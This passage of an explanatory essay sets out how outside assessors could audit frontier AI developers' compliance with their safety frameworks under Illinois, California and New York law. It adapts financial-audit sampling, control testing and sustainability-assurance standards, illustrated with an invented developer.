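The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, public reports and truthful statements. If the auditor finds material deviations, the report must describe and explain them, give the rationale for them, and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people and given them the power to carry out these duties. The auditor sets out the methods used and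 the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor signs the report. Other rules cover conflicts of interest and payment.

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so each auditor will have to. Under the original 24-hour limit, the invented developer escalated 91.5% of its alerts on time. One auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might call it a material deviation because most of the late alerts concerned the same weakness in one safeguard. The Act also doesn't specify what period each audit covers, or whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance. It requires only that the work be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

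The Act gives auditors fairly strong access. An auditor can see everything "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. These restrictions are sensible for material on biological weapons, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a conclusion two years later.

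The public sees only a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still keep the permitted redactions. Legislators exempted unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so they expected officials to hold such copies sometimes. But the auditor may often be the only outsider who has read the whole report.

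The Act requires the auditor to check compliance with only part of it, although the law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. The auditor would look at incidents mainly through the framework, which has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

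The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't limit how much of that risk a developer may take, so a developer could choose poor thresholds, follow them and receive a clean report.

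The audited section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and checking compliance with this ban is the closest the auditor comes to judging safety. If the invented developer's own tests contradicted its claim that the remaining risk is very low, the auditor would have a deviation to report. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer can be badly wrong about the risk and still comply.

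### What other laws and agreements require

Illinois modelled much of its Act on California's SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier* (2025) explains. Singer and colleagues describe the California approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. SB 53 does not require outside audits, though Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that earlier proposals would have required them. Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", in the words of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a developer that used none can say so.

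In September 2026 California added two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting the audits it covers. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the governor's executive order of 18 September brought some of these deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at frontier companies.

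Between drafts of SB 813, legislators shifted the focus of audits from the safety of models to the procedures around them. In an earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security under state law. In the final version, an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, so the evidence is almost by definition about process. Yet when the governor signed the bills, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, called third-party auditors "essential to ensuring AI is safe", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. People who hear that a developer has passed an audit may well conclude that its AI is safe.

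Legislators also reduced the weight an audit carries in court. In an early draft of SB 813, certification was a defence against a claim for harm. In a later draft, it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is relevant to such a claim but not conclusive. This seems right, because a compliance finding reveals little about harm.

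The most useful provision in California's AB 1405 may be its requirement that auditors report the limits of their work, including anything in scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois requires a description of methods and of the information the auditor reviewed, but doesn't explicitly require a list of what the auditor couldn't see. The California report goes to the company, however, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

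New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in final form in March 2026, is similar to SB 53 and also requires no audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), which the office could perhaps use to make the required documents more specific. In Virginia, a legislative commission is studying how to license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

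In the European Union, companies can sign the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. A signatory is exempt, for instance, if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The evaluators test the model but do not audit the company, which itself reviews whether it has followed its own framework. When a signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why, much as in Illinois. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require independent audits of very large online platforms, as Cooley notes.

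Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is not legally binding, and the National Law Review points out that it has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or on publishing their findings.

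Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls are therefore judged against whatever the company intended. If the invented developer had intended alerts to wait a week, an assessor who found them waiting a week would have to report that the control was working. The assessment covers operating effectiveness but not whether the design was good. The framework that Illinois requires is at least a public record of what the company intended.

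### Liability for false statements

The three state laws also penalise false statements, whether or not anyone has audited them. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, published by Public.Law, bans a large developer from making false statements about whether it implements and complies with its framework, with the same good-faith exemption as Illinois. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators added the exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while the bill was under discussion. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar ban in New York.

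In Illinois the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue under the Act. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the audit rule covers, one with revenue of $500 million. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more than the penalty.

The threat is also greater for some of the invented developer's three statements than for others. A few timestamps could show that it didn't escalate every alert on time. Showing that its evidence doesn't support its risk assessment would take expert witnesses, who might disagree. "The remaining risk is very low" is almost impossible to challenge, because a court would have to find both that the risk was higher and that the developer had no reasonable basis for calling it very low. A cautious lawyer would therefore steer the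 developer away from claims about 24-hour limits and towards claims about low risk, which is the opposite of what an assessor needs.

An audit partly corrects this. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. Once an auditor has told the invented developer about 34 late alerts, the developer can hardly keep claiming in good faith that it escalated every alert on time.

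## Testing whether the stated process was followed

Financial auditors usually begin by following a single case from start to finish to learn how the process runs in practice. They then judge the design of each control before testing how it operated over the audit period. This order saves effort, because counting how often staff followed a rule is of little use if the rule couldn't have caught the problem.

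### Following one release

The first step is what auditors call a walkthrough, in which the assessor follows one release through the whole process. Suppose the assessor picks the invented developer's July release. Testers ran the framework's list of tests and wrote a report, the safety lead signed the report in the ticketing system, and an engineer made the model available to customers. The assessor asks to see each stage in the systems that staff used, and asks who did the work, what information they had, what record they left, and what they would have done if the result had been bad.

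The engineer mentions that the release tool doesn't check for the safety lead's signature. The engineer normally checks the ticket for it before releasing a model, so the framework's rule depends on one person's habit. The assessor couldn't have learned this from the framework or from 12 signed tickets.

Examining one case is enough to expose a weak design like this. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body that represents auditors, lists several things to consider when a control involves reviewing someone else's work, including the reviewers' competence and authority, the information they use, and the steps they take when a result differs significantly from what they expected. A safety lead's review falls short on these points if they can sign off on a release but lack the authority to delay it, or if the only information they receive is a one-page summary.

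A walkthrough of one release can't show that the other 11 went the same way. The assessor should also choose which release to walk through, because a developer would naturally offer one that went well.

### Asking, watching, reading and redoing

*Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* describes several ways to test whether a control operated. The main ones are inquiry (asking people), observation (watching them work), inspection (reading their records) and reperformance (independently carrying out the control again).

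Inquiry takes the least effort and provides the weakest evidence. If the assessor asks the safety lead whether they read every test report before signing, they will probably say yes, whether or not it is true. Even honest people tend to describe the rule rather than what they did on a busy day. The PCAOB therefore doesn't accept inquiry of company staff by itself as support for a conclusion that a control is effective. More interviews don't solve the problem, because under the board's rules more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality. Protiviti's *PCAOB Issues Staff Update and Preview of 2019 Inspection Observations* describes inspectors finding auditors who had still relied on what a company's staff told them without corroborating it.

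A survey of compliance staff at financial firms suggests that the gap between what firms say about their oversight and what they can document can be large. In ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), 81% of respondents agreed that their oversight of AI matched the risk, but only 51% were confident they could produce documentation of it at short notice. An assessor who only asked about the oversight would get a much better impression than one who asked for the documents. Some firms without documents may still oversee AI well, but the assessor couldn't tell which.

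Interviews are still useful for finding out where to look. Kim and colleagues provide a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, with questions for each person. At the invented developer, the testers might assume that the engineers confirm which version of the model is being tested, while the engineers assume that the testers do. No record would reveal this gap, because neither group knows that a record is missing.

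Observation gives the assessor first-hand evidence, but only of what happens during the visit, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. For example, staff will probably be more careful than usual in a release meeting that the assessor attends.

Inspection covers the whole period and would make up most of the work on the invented developer's claims. Its main danger is that a genuine record can show very little. According to the Center for Audit Quality, confirming that someone signed off a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. An assessor has to look for evidence of the review itself, such as results that the reviewer questioned or tests that they sent back. Suppose nine of the invented developer's 12 sign-offs include comments on particular results, while the other three consist of the word "approved". For one of those three, the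 safety lead signed four minutes after a 90-page report arrived. The framework requires only a signature, so all 12 releases comply with it. The assessor should report both the compliance and the four-minute interval.

In reperformance, the assessor uses the same test report and framework to decide independently whether the model should have passed. If the assessor would have refused, the control may have failed even if the paperwork is perfect. Agreement is less informative, because a safety lead who approves everything unread will be right whenever the model should pass. Reperformance also does not check the test results themselves, and checking them by re-running the developer's evaluations takes much more work.

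### SOC 2 reports

Technology companies already pay accountants for this kind of testing. In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls of a service organisation, such as a cloud host, whose customers depend on those controls but can't inspect them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a vendor's guide, describes two types of report. For a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were suitably designed at one point in time. For a Type 2 report, they judge whether the controls operated effectively over three to twelve months.

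Most SOC 2 reports are private, but METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, has published one. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform on which it runs its evaluations. The accounting firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 to meet its security commitments. This conclusion holds only if METR's controls operated effectively on that date and Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own. Insight Assurance didn't examine Amazon's controls. It signed the report on 16 December, four and a half months after the date the opinion covers.

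For example, METR reviews its staff's access to its systems every quarter. In a Type 1 engagement, accountants consider whether a quarterly review is a sensible control. In a Type 2 engagement, they would look for evidence that the reviews took place, although a three-month period would normally contain only one. Neither type of engagement would assess the quality of METR's evaluations of AI models, because the criteria here concern security.

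The result can depend heavily on which period the assessor examines. The invented developer was late in escalating four alerts in the first half of the year and 30 in the second. If the alerts arrived evenly, 200 in each half, its failure rate rose from 2% to 15%. An assessor who covered only January to June would conclude that the company was fairly well run, so the developer shouldn't be able to choose the period once it knows how the year went.

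Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose security certifications of this kind, but find little evidence that anyone currently provides assurance over whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks. The method of a Type 2 report would suit that task well, but the criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so a developer could meet all of them without having a frontier AI framework. The AICPA is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

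### How many alerts to check

An assessor who tests a control that staff performed 400 times will often check only a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the alerts went wrong. One alert chosen at random is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants this probability to be 5% or less, so that a clean sample would be an unlikely piece of luck if failures were really that common. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

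*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which the assessor rounds up to 59.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Alerts to check, if none has failed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes a very large population. With only 400 alerts, a sample of 55 would be enough to rule out a 5% rate, but assessors often use 59.

The invented developer was late with 34 of its 400 alerts, or 8.5%. A random sample of 59 would contain about five late alerts, with about a 0.3% chance of containing none. Once the assessor finds a failure, the sample of 59 no longer rules out a 5% failure rate. With exactly one failure, the assessor would need a sample of 93 to rule it out.

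Sampling is a good way to find out whether a control works most of the time, but the developer claimed that it escalated *every* alert. If only one of the 400 alerts had been escalated late, a sample of 59 would have caught it about 15% of the time. A clean sample supports the statement that staff escalated at least 95% of alerts on time, and the developer would have to limit its claim to that.

The assessor could instead check all 400. The PCAOB suggests examining every item when, for instance, the auditor can automate the test effectively. This is becoming normal in financial audits. In November, the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced software that analyses every transaction in selected areas of an audit. A short script can compare the 400 pairs of timestamps, but it can't show whether the duty manager understood an alert or acted on it. The assessor could therefore run the script on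 all 400 and then read 59 of them closely.

The arithmetic works only if the assessor draws the sample at random from the complete list. An assessor who picks out suspicious alerts may well find more failures, but the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to project results from items selected this way onto the rest. If the developer picks the alerts, a clean result is almost no evidence that the process was followed.

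To find alerts that staff never logged, the assessor has to work in the other direction, from the monitoring system's raw output to the log. Financial auditors check warehouse inventory in both directions. They trace entries in the books to goods on the shelves to check that the recorded goods exist, and trace goods on the shelves back to the books to check that the company recorded everything.

### Why all 12 releases

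Sampling does not work for the releases, because the formula requires a sample of 59 and there are only 12. If the developer skipped one assessment, an assessor who checks six releases at random has a 50% chance of finding it. Checking 11 raises the chance to about 92%, which is still below 95%, so the assessor would need to read all 12 files.

The PCAOB also lists a small number of large-value items as a reason to examine every item, and a developer's closest equivalent is its releases. One skipped assessment could matter more than 30 late alerts. The skipped assessment is also likely to be for the release that staff rushed out before a competitor's launch, so the 11 good files are weak evidence about the missing one.

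### Missing, backdated and late records

Suppose two of the 59 sampled alerts have no record of who received them. The developer may suggest that the assessor replace them with two others. Under the PCAOB's sampling rules, an auditor ordinarily counts such items as failures if no other procedure can settle the matter. Counting them as failures may be unfair to a manager who dealt with an alert by phone, but replacing them would let a developer improve its results by losing its worst records.

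Backdated records usually contradict something else. A sign-off dated 3 March may have a ticket number that falls between two tickets from June, or may refer to a test that staff hadn't yet run. The file's version history may show that someone created it the week before the assessor arrived. The assessor should therefore export records directly from the system where possible, instead of accepting copies, and ask who has permission to change the system's timestamps. The PCAOB requires auditors to change or extend their procedures when something suggests that a document isn't authentic, and to resolve any conflict between pieces of evidence, though it doesn't expect them to be experts in authenticating documents.

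Some of the best evidence comes from records created for purposes other than assessment. A three-day test run, for example, leaves traces in computing usage logs, and in an invoice if the developer rents its computers. If the test report describes a long run in March but the logs show no activity then, the report is wrong about the date or the test. An invoice from an outside cloud provider is about as close as an assessor will get to the letter a bank sends an auditor to confirm a client's balance. These records are becoming more valuable because language models can quickly write convincing minutes for meetings that never took place.

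Staff may also reconstruct a record honestly. If the safety lead writes a memo in November about why they approved the July release, and dates it November, the assessor can use it as evidence of what the lead remembers. But by then the lead knows the release went smoothly, and may recall fewer doubts than they had in July.

The PCAOB's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* explains that an earlier deadline for completing audit files leaves less opportunity to alter them improperly. A developer could similarly lock each release file within a few days and send the assessor a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The code would prove that the file existed when the code was sent, but not that its contents were true.

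### Using the developer's internal auditors

An outside assessor who visits once a year sees much less than someone who works at the company. Large companies in other industries usually have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board and checks the company's governance, risk management and controls. Internal auditors can attend release meetings all year, so their presence is less likely to change how people behave, and they can read material that the developer wouldn't let outsiders copy.

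Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored don't mention an internal audit team. Gomez and colleagues set out how a developer could build one with its own staff, an outside provider or a mixture of the two. They note that using its own staff reduces the risk of leaks but raises more doubts about independence. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must make someone responsible for giving the board, or an equivalent body, assurance about how they manage systemic risk. An internal audit team could do that work.

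The PCAOB lets an outside auditor use internal auditors' work after judging their competence and objectivity and testing some of what they did. The outside auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, and has to do more of the work directly as the risk and the judgement required increase. Even a competent internal auditor is a poor source on whether releases were rushed if they report to the executive in charge of those releases.

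Suppose the invented developer's internal auditors had already tested 59 alerts. The assessor might recheck 15 of those, test 15 others, and rely on the rest of the internal work if the results agree. The assessor should personally read every file for the 12 releases, because there are few releases and each involves a lot of judgement.

Internal audit is probably also more useful for some controls than for others. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and incident response, and audits of governance, such as who can stop a release. Findings about the model go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and checking those findings takes scarce specialists. Access controls and decision rights change more slowly, and ordinary audit skills are much more useful for checking them.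 An assessor can therefore more safely rely on six-month-old internal work about who can open the model's weights than on equally old work about whether its safeguards resist attack.

### When there is only control evidence

All the tests so far concern the developer's controls. How much they can support depends on what else the assessor can check. Auditors often express this with a simple model:

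AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the auditor approves a materially wrong claim. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that the claim would be wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own direct checks miss it too.

Suppose an assessor wants an audit risk of 5%. They cautiously set IR at 1, assuming the claim would certainly be wrong without controls. After testing the controls, they set CR at 0.5. Then DR must be 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.10, so the direct checks must catch nine out of ten of the errors that get past the controls. Writing to the bank can achieve this for a cash balance, and comparing the timestamps can achieve it for the claim about alerts, at least for alerts in the log.

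The assessor has no comparable check for the invented developer's claim that the remaining risk is very low. With no substantive test, DR is 1 and audit risk is 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 50%. If the assessor could re-run enough of the evaluations to catch 30% of the remaining errors, DR would be 0.7 and audit risk would still be 35%.

To reach 5% through controls alone, the assessor would need a control risk of 0.05, meaning a procedure that catches 95% of errors. A clean sample of 59 shows only that staff followed the procedure at least 95% of the time, which they could do even if the procedure caught no errors.

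These numbers are illustrative. The PCAOB describes audit risk as depending on these components but doesn't give a formula for multiplying them, and no auditor can measure a control risk of 0.5. Multiplying also treats the three components as independent, but commercial pressure could both make a claim more likely to be wrong and weaken the controls that should catch the error. If the assessor had estimated each component on its own, the true risk would then be higher than the product.

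Financial auditors don't rely on controls alone. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, an auditor with good evidence that controls work can ordinarily do less testing of the figures themselves. The international standard ISA 330 still requires some of this substantive testing for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low the assessed risk. An assessor who approved the claim of very low risk after examining only controls would be doing what ISA 330 forbids for a company's accounts. The assessor can properly give an opinion on the controls alone, as accountants do in a SOC 2 report, as long as it doesn't extend to the risk.

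### What the AICPA and AIUC offering adds

In October 2026 the AICPA began to combine its control reports with direct tests of AI products. Its partner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies and insures AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Their offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

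The main addition is a substantive test. Under AIUC-1, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC runs thousands of adversarial prompts against it before issuing a certificate, according to the accounting firm Sensiba (2026). Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, says AIUC then repeats tests of the agent's behaviour every quarter. In the audit risk model, these tests reduce detection risk for claims such as "our agent doesn't reveal customers' data". If the agent does reveal data, a tester has a reasonable chance of seeing it happen instead of having to infer it from the company's procedures.

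Roles are less clearly separated than in an ordinary SOC 2 engagement. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to develop AIUC-1, says AIUC's team also works with companies to fix the gaps it finds. Schellman's chief executive argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls it examines (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*), and that test seems worth applying here too.

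AIUC-1 certification is mainly useful to a business choosing an AI agent. KPMG had one of its agents certified, a tool that interviews staff to record their expertise. CFO Dive quotes a KPMG representative as saying the certificate is evidence of rigour but doesn't eliminate risk. A frontier developer's safety claims cover much more than one product, including models that only its own staff use, and they concern harms too rare for a quarterly test to observe. AIUC-1 has requirements on catastrophic misuse, but CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises them as "implement or document guardrails", which suggests a company could meet them with a document alone.

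## How sustainability assurers handle judgements, narratives and forecasts

Much of a company's yearly sustainability report is as hard to check as an AI developer's risk report. The report may give a factory's metered water use, but it may also say that the company applies a labour policy to its suppliers, or that its emissions will fall by 40% in ten years. Assurers, the outside firms that check these reports, have had to decide what they can honestly sign for each kind of claim.

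Sustainability assurers have been able to use ISAE 3000, whose general rules on criteria, evidence and the two levels of assurance cover judgements, narratives and forecasts. The IAASB has now written a separate standard, ISSA 5000, which keeps those rules and adds much more detail on narratives and forecasts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) reproduces the full text. The standard takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so the first calendar-year reports it must cover are those for 2027, though assurers may apply it earlier.

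Australia is among the countries that have adopted ISSA 5000, according to IAASB's *Understanding International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*. IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, notes that ISAE 3000 will no longer apply to sustainability reports in such countries. ISAE 3000 will continue to apply to other non-financial subjects, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), so an assessor of an AI developer would still use it but could also borrow methods from ISSA 5000.

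### Meters and narratives

For metered quantities, assurers can do substantive tests much like a financial auditor's. They compare reported fuel use with suppliers' invoices, check conversion factors against government publications, or send samples of coal for analysis. They also look for inconsistent figures, and might ask, for example, why a factory that ran for the same hours as last year reports 20% lower emissions from electricity.

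Some narrative claims are fairly easy to check. An assurer can confirm that a company adopted a supplier code in March by reading the code and the board's minutes, if the company keeps proper minutes. A claim to have "a strong safety culture" is much harder to check, because it depends on judgement and managers have a reason to judge generously. ISSA 5000 has no special test for such claims and leaves the assurer to decide how much evidence is enough.

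The standard is more helpful on how narratives mislead. Its examples include superlatives that the evidence can't support, vague wording where a precise figure was available, and good news in large type with bad news in small type. In another, a mining company describes restoring land at three sites but omits two badly degraded sites it has no plans to restore.

An assurer can't add up errors in wording as it can errors in figures, but it can highlight the faulty passages in a copy of the report and check whether they are biased in the same direction. Several small exaggerations, each harmless alone, may together make the report misleading if they all favour the company. The company corrects them by rewording or deleting the passages.

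This method would work well on an AI developer's risk report. Suppose the invented developer describes three days of work by two contractors as "extensive expert testing", and says that staff escalated "almost all" alerts on time when the figure was 91.5%. The assessor could highlight both phrases and ask the developer to print the actual figures.

Many narratives describe a process, such as how a company identifies climate risks. An assurer with a narrow scope concludes only that the description matches the process as the company designed it and put it into use. With a wider scope, the assurer also concludes that the process was suitable, or that it worked throughout the year. Readers could easily miss the difference. Under the narrow scope, the assurer doesn't have to test whether the process worked, but must ask the company to correct any text that the assurer knows wrongly implies it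 did.

### Testing a forecast

Assurers cannot check a forecast for 2035 against the facts until 2035. According to the accountancy body ACCA, as uncertainty increases, assurers focus less on verifying outcomes and more on judging whether the assumptions, methods and disclosures are reasonable.

For reasonable assurance, ISSA 5000 requires the assurer to do at least one of three things: test how the company made the forecast, including its method, assumptions and data; make an independent estimate; or use evidence from events that happen before the assurance report is signed. For limited assurance, the assurer must evaluate whether the methods are appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes to them make sense, but does not have to test the assumptions and data.

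Suppose a manufacturer with 40 old boilers emits 1,000,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. Replacing a boiler saves 10,000 tons a year, so the company forecasts annual emissions of 600,000 tons in ten years, assuming it replaces four boilers a year. The assurer finds that the board has approved money for two a year and has discussed paying for a third. Replacing two a year would cut emissions to 800,000 tons and three a year to 700,000, so the evidence supports a forecast between those figures. The assurer can therefore call the company's forecast unreasonable without knowing what emissions will turn out to be.

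The standard suggests comparing the assumptions in a forecast with those the company uses elsewhere in its business. This is the most useful check here because managers would lose money by budgeting on optimistic assumptions, but they risk fairly little by putting them in a sustainability report.

When a company sets a target, the assurer checks whether managers intend to pursue it, are able to, and have a reasonable basis for it. The assurer doesn't have to gather evidence or reach a conclusion on whether the company will meet the target. The assurer may also add a warning. The model warning for a forecast is that actual results are likely to differ, perhaps materially. In the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the sample reports with a climate transition plan warn readers that the plan includes hypothetical assumptions about events that may not occur, and that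 they shouldn't use it for other purposes.

The invented developer's claim that its remaining risk is very low is a forecast that leaves out its assumptions. An assessor who followed the sustainability rules would ask the developer to state them. One might be that attackers will keep to methods the developer already knows. If the developer's own security team is budgeting for new kinds of attack every month, the developer can't reasonably assume in its risk report that there will be none. The assessor could report this contradiction without estimating the risk.

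The comparison is less helpful when it comes to checking past forecasts. An assurer can check the manufacturer's earlier forecasts against its actual emissions, because new figures come in every year. A developer will probably never build up such a record for its forecasts about catastrophes.

### One labour policy at two levels of assurance

Suppose an invented clothing company has 200 suppliers and reports that it applied its supplier labour policy throughout the year. Under the policy, an inspector must visit every supplier once a year and check workers' ages and pay. The assurer's work might look like this:

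| Task | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the policy works | Read it and ask the purchasing managers | Also evaluate the design of the controls and test whether staff applied them all year |
| Check the list of suppliers | Agree the total with the company's records | Also compare the list with payments to suppliers |
| Check the inspections | Ask for the inspection reports on 10 suppliers | Ask for 50, and ask the inspection firms to confirm their visits |
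| Check late changes to the company's report | Ask managers about them | Obtain evidence that the changes were appropriate |

The sample sizes are invented because the IAASB doesn't set any, but sample size greatly affects an assurer's chance of missing a problem. If inspectors never visited 20 of the 200 suppliers, a random sample of 10 has about a 34% chance of including none of those 20. With a sample of 50, the chance is about 0.2%.

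The assurer can rely much more on people's answers in a limited assurance engagement than in a reasonable assurance engagement. For reasonable assurance, the assurer must also treat the possibility that managers override controls as a high risk of fraud.

Even in a limited assurance engagement, an assurer who finds a sign that the company's statement may be materially wrong must keep investigating until it is clear whether the statement is materially wrong. If one of the 10 inspection reports is missing, that could be such a sign. The work on that matter can become as deep as in a reasonable assurance engagement.

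If the assurer finds no material problems, they write in the limited assurance report that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company's statement about its labour policy is materially misstated. In the reasonable assurance report, they give the opinion that the statement is fairly stated in all material respects. Neither conclusion covers whether the inspectors would have noticed an underage worker.

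A limited assurance report must also state that its level of assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. It has to summarise the work in some detail, because readers can't otherwise tell how much the assurer did. A reasonable assurance report describes the work only briefly, and the IAASB acknowledges that the weaker engagement can look more thorough as a result.

Experiments provide only modest evidence that readers can tell limited from reasonable assurance. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports*, found that assurance made a report seem more reliable. The level of assurance mattered mainly in combination with who gave it, and readers placed more confidence in reasonable assurance when it came from a large accounting firm. A reader who pays more attention to the firm's name than to the wording could easily place too much trust in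 a limited-assurance conclusion about an AI developer.

### When the assurer can't give a clean conclusion

An assurer first asks the company to correct any material error. If the invented developer changes "we escalated every alert on time" to "we escalated 366 of 400 alerts on time", the assessor can give a clean conclusion on the new sentence. A clean conclusion therefore means that the company described its performance accurately, even if that performance was poor.

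If the company refuses, or the assurer couldn't get the evidence, the conclusion depends on how far the problem spreads:

| Problem | Material but contained | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The report is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The assurer can't get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

A problem is "pervasive" if it isn't confined to particular parts of the report, if it affects a substantial proportion of it, or if it concerns something fundamental to readers' understanding. Assurers have to judge this, and could disagree about the same case.

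In a qualified conclusion, the assurer accepts the report "except for" a stated matter. If a flood destroyed the clothing company's inspection records for one small country, the assurer could accept the rest of the company's statement and explain the gap. In an adverse conclusion, the assurer says the report doesn't meet the criteria. The assurer might reach this conclusion if most of the inspections never took place but the company claimed they had.

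In a disclaimer, the assurer refuses to give a conclusion. In the IAASB's sample, the assurer writes that it could not obtain enough evidence and therefore does "not express a conclusion". The sample omits the usual summary of work, and under ISSA 5000 the report also omits the section on the company's other published information, because more detail might overshadow the refusal. Where the law allows, the assurer can withdraw instead, but then the public may never learn that there was a problem.

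One rule on disclaimers would be particularly useful with AI developers. Managers must sign a statement that they have given the assurer all the relevant information and the access they agreed to. If they refuse, or the assurer seriously doubts their integrity, the assurer must disclaim or withdraw. An executive who is willing to leave a model off a list, knowing that staff used it internally without an assessment, might still refuse to sign a statement that the list is complete.

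An assurer who can't see important evidence can't just mention the gap in a note. Under the standard, assurers may add a paragraph that draws attention to a matter without changing their conclusion, but they can't use it as a substitute for a qualified or adverse conclusion. If the invented developer withheld the test results for three of its 12 releases, an assessor who gave a clean conclusion with a footnote about "access arrangements" would break this rule. The assessor would have to qualify the conclusion or disclaim one.

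### Who buys assurance, and what it is worth

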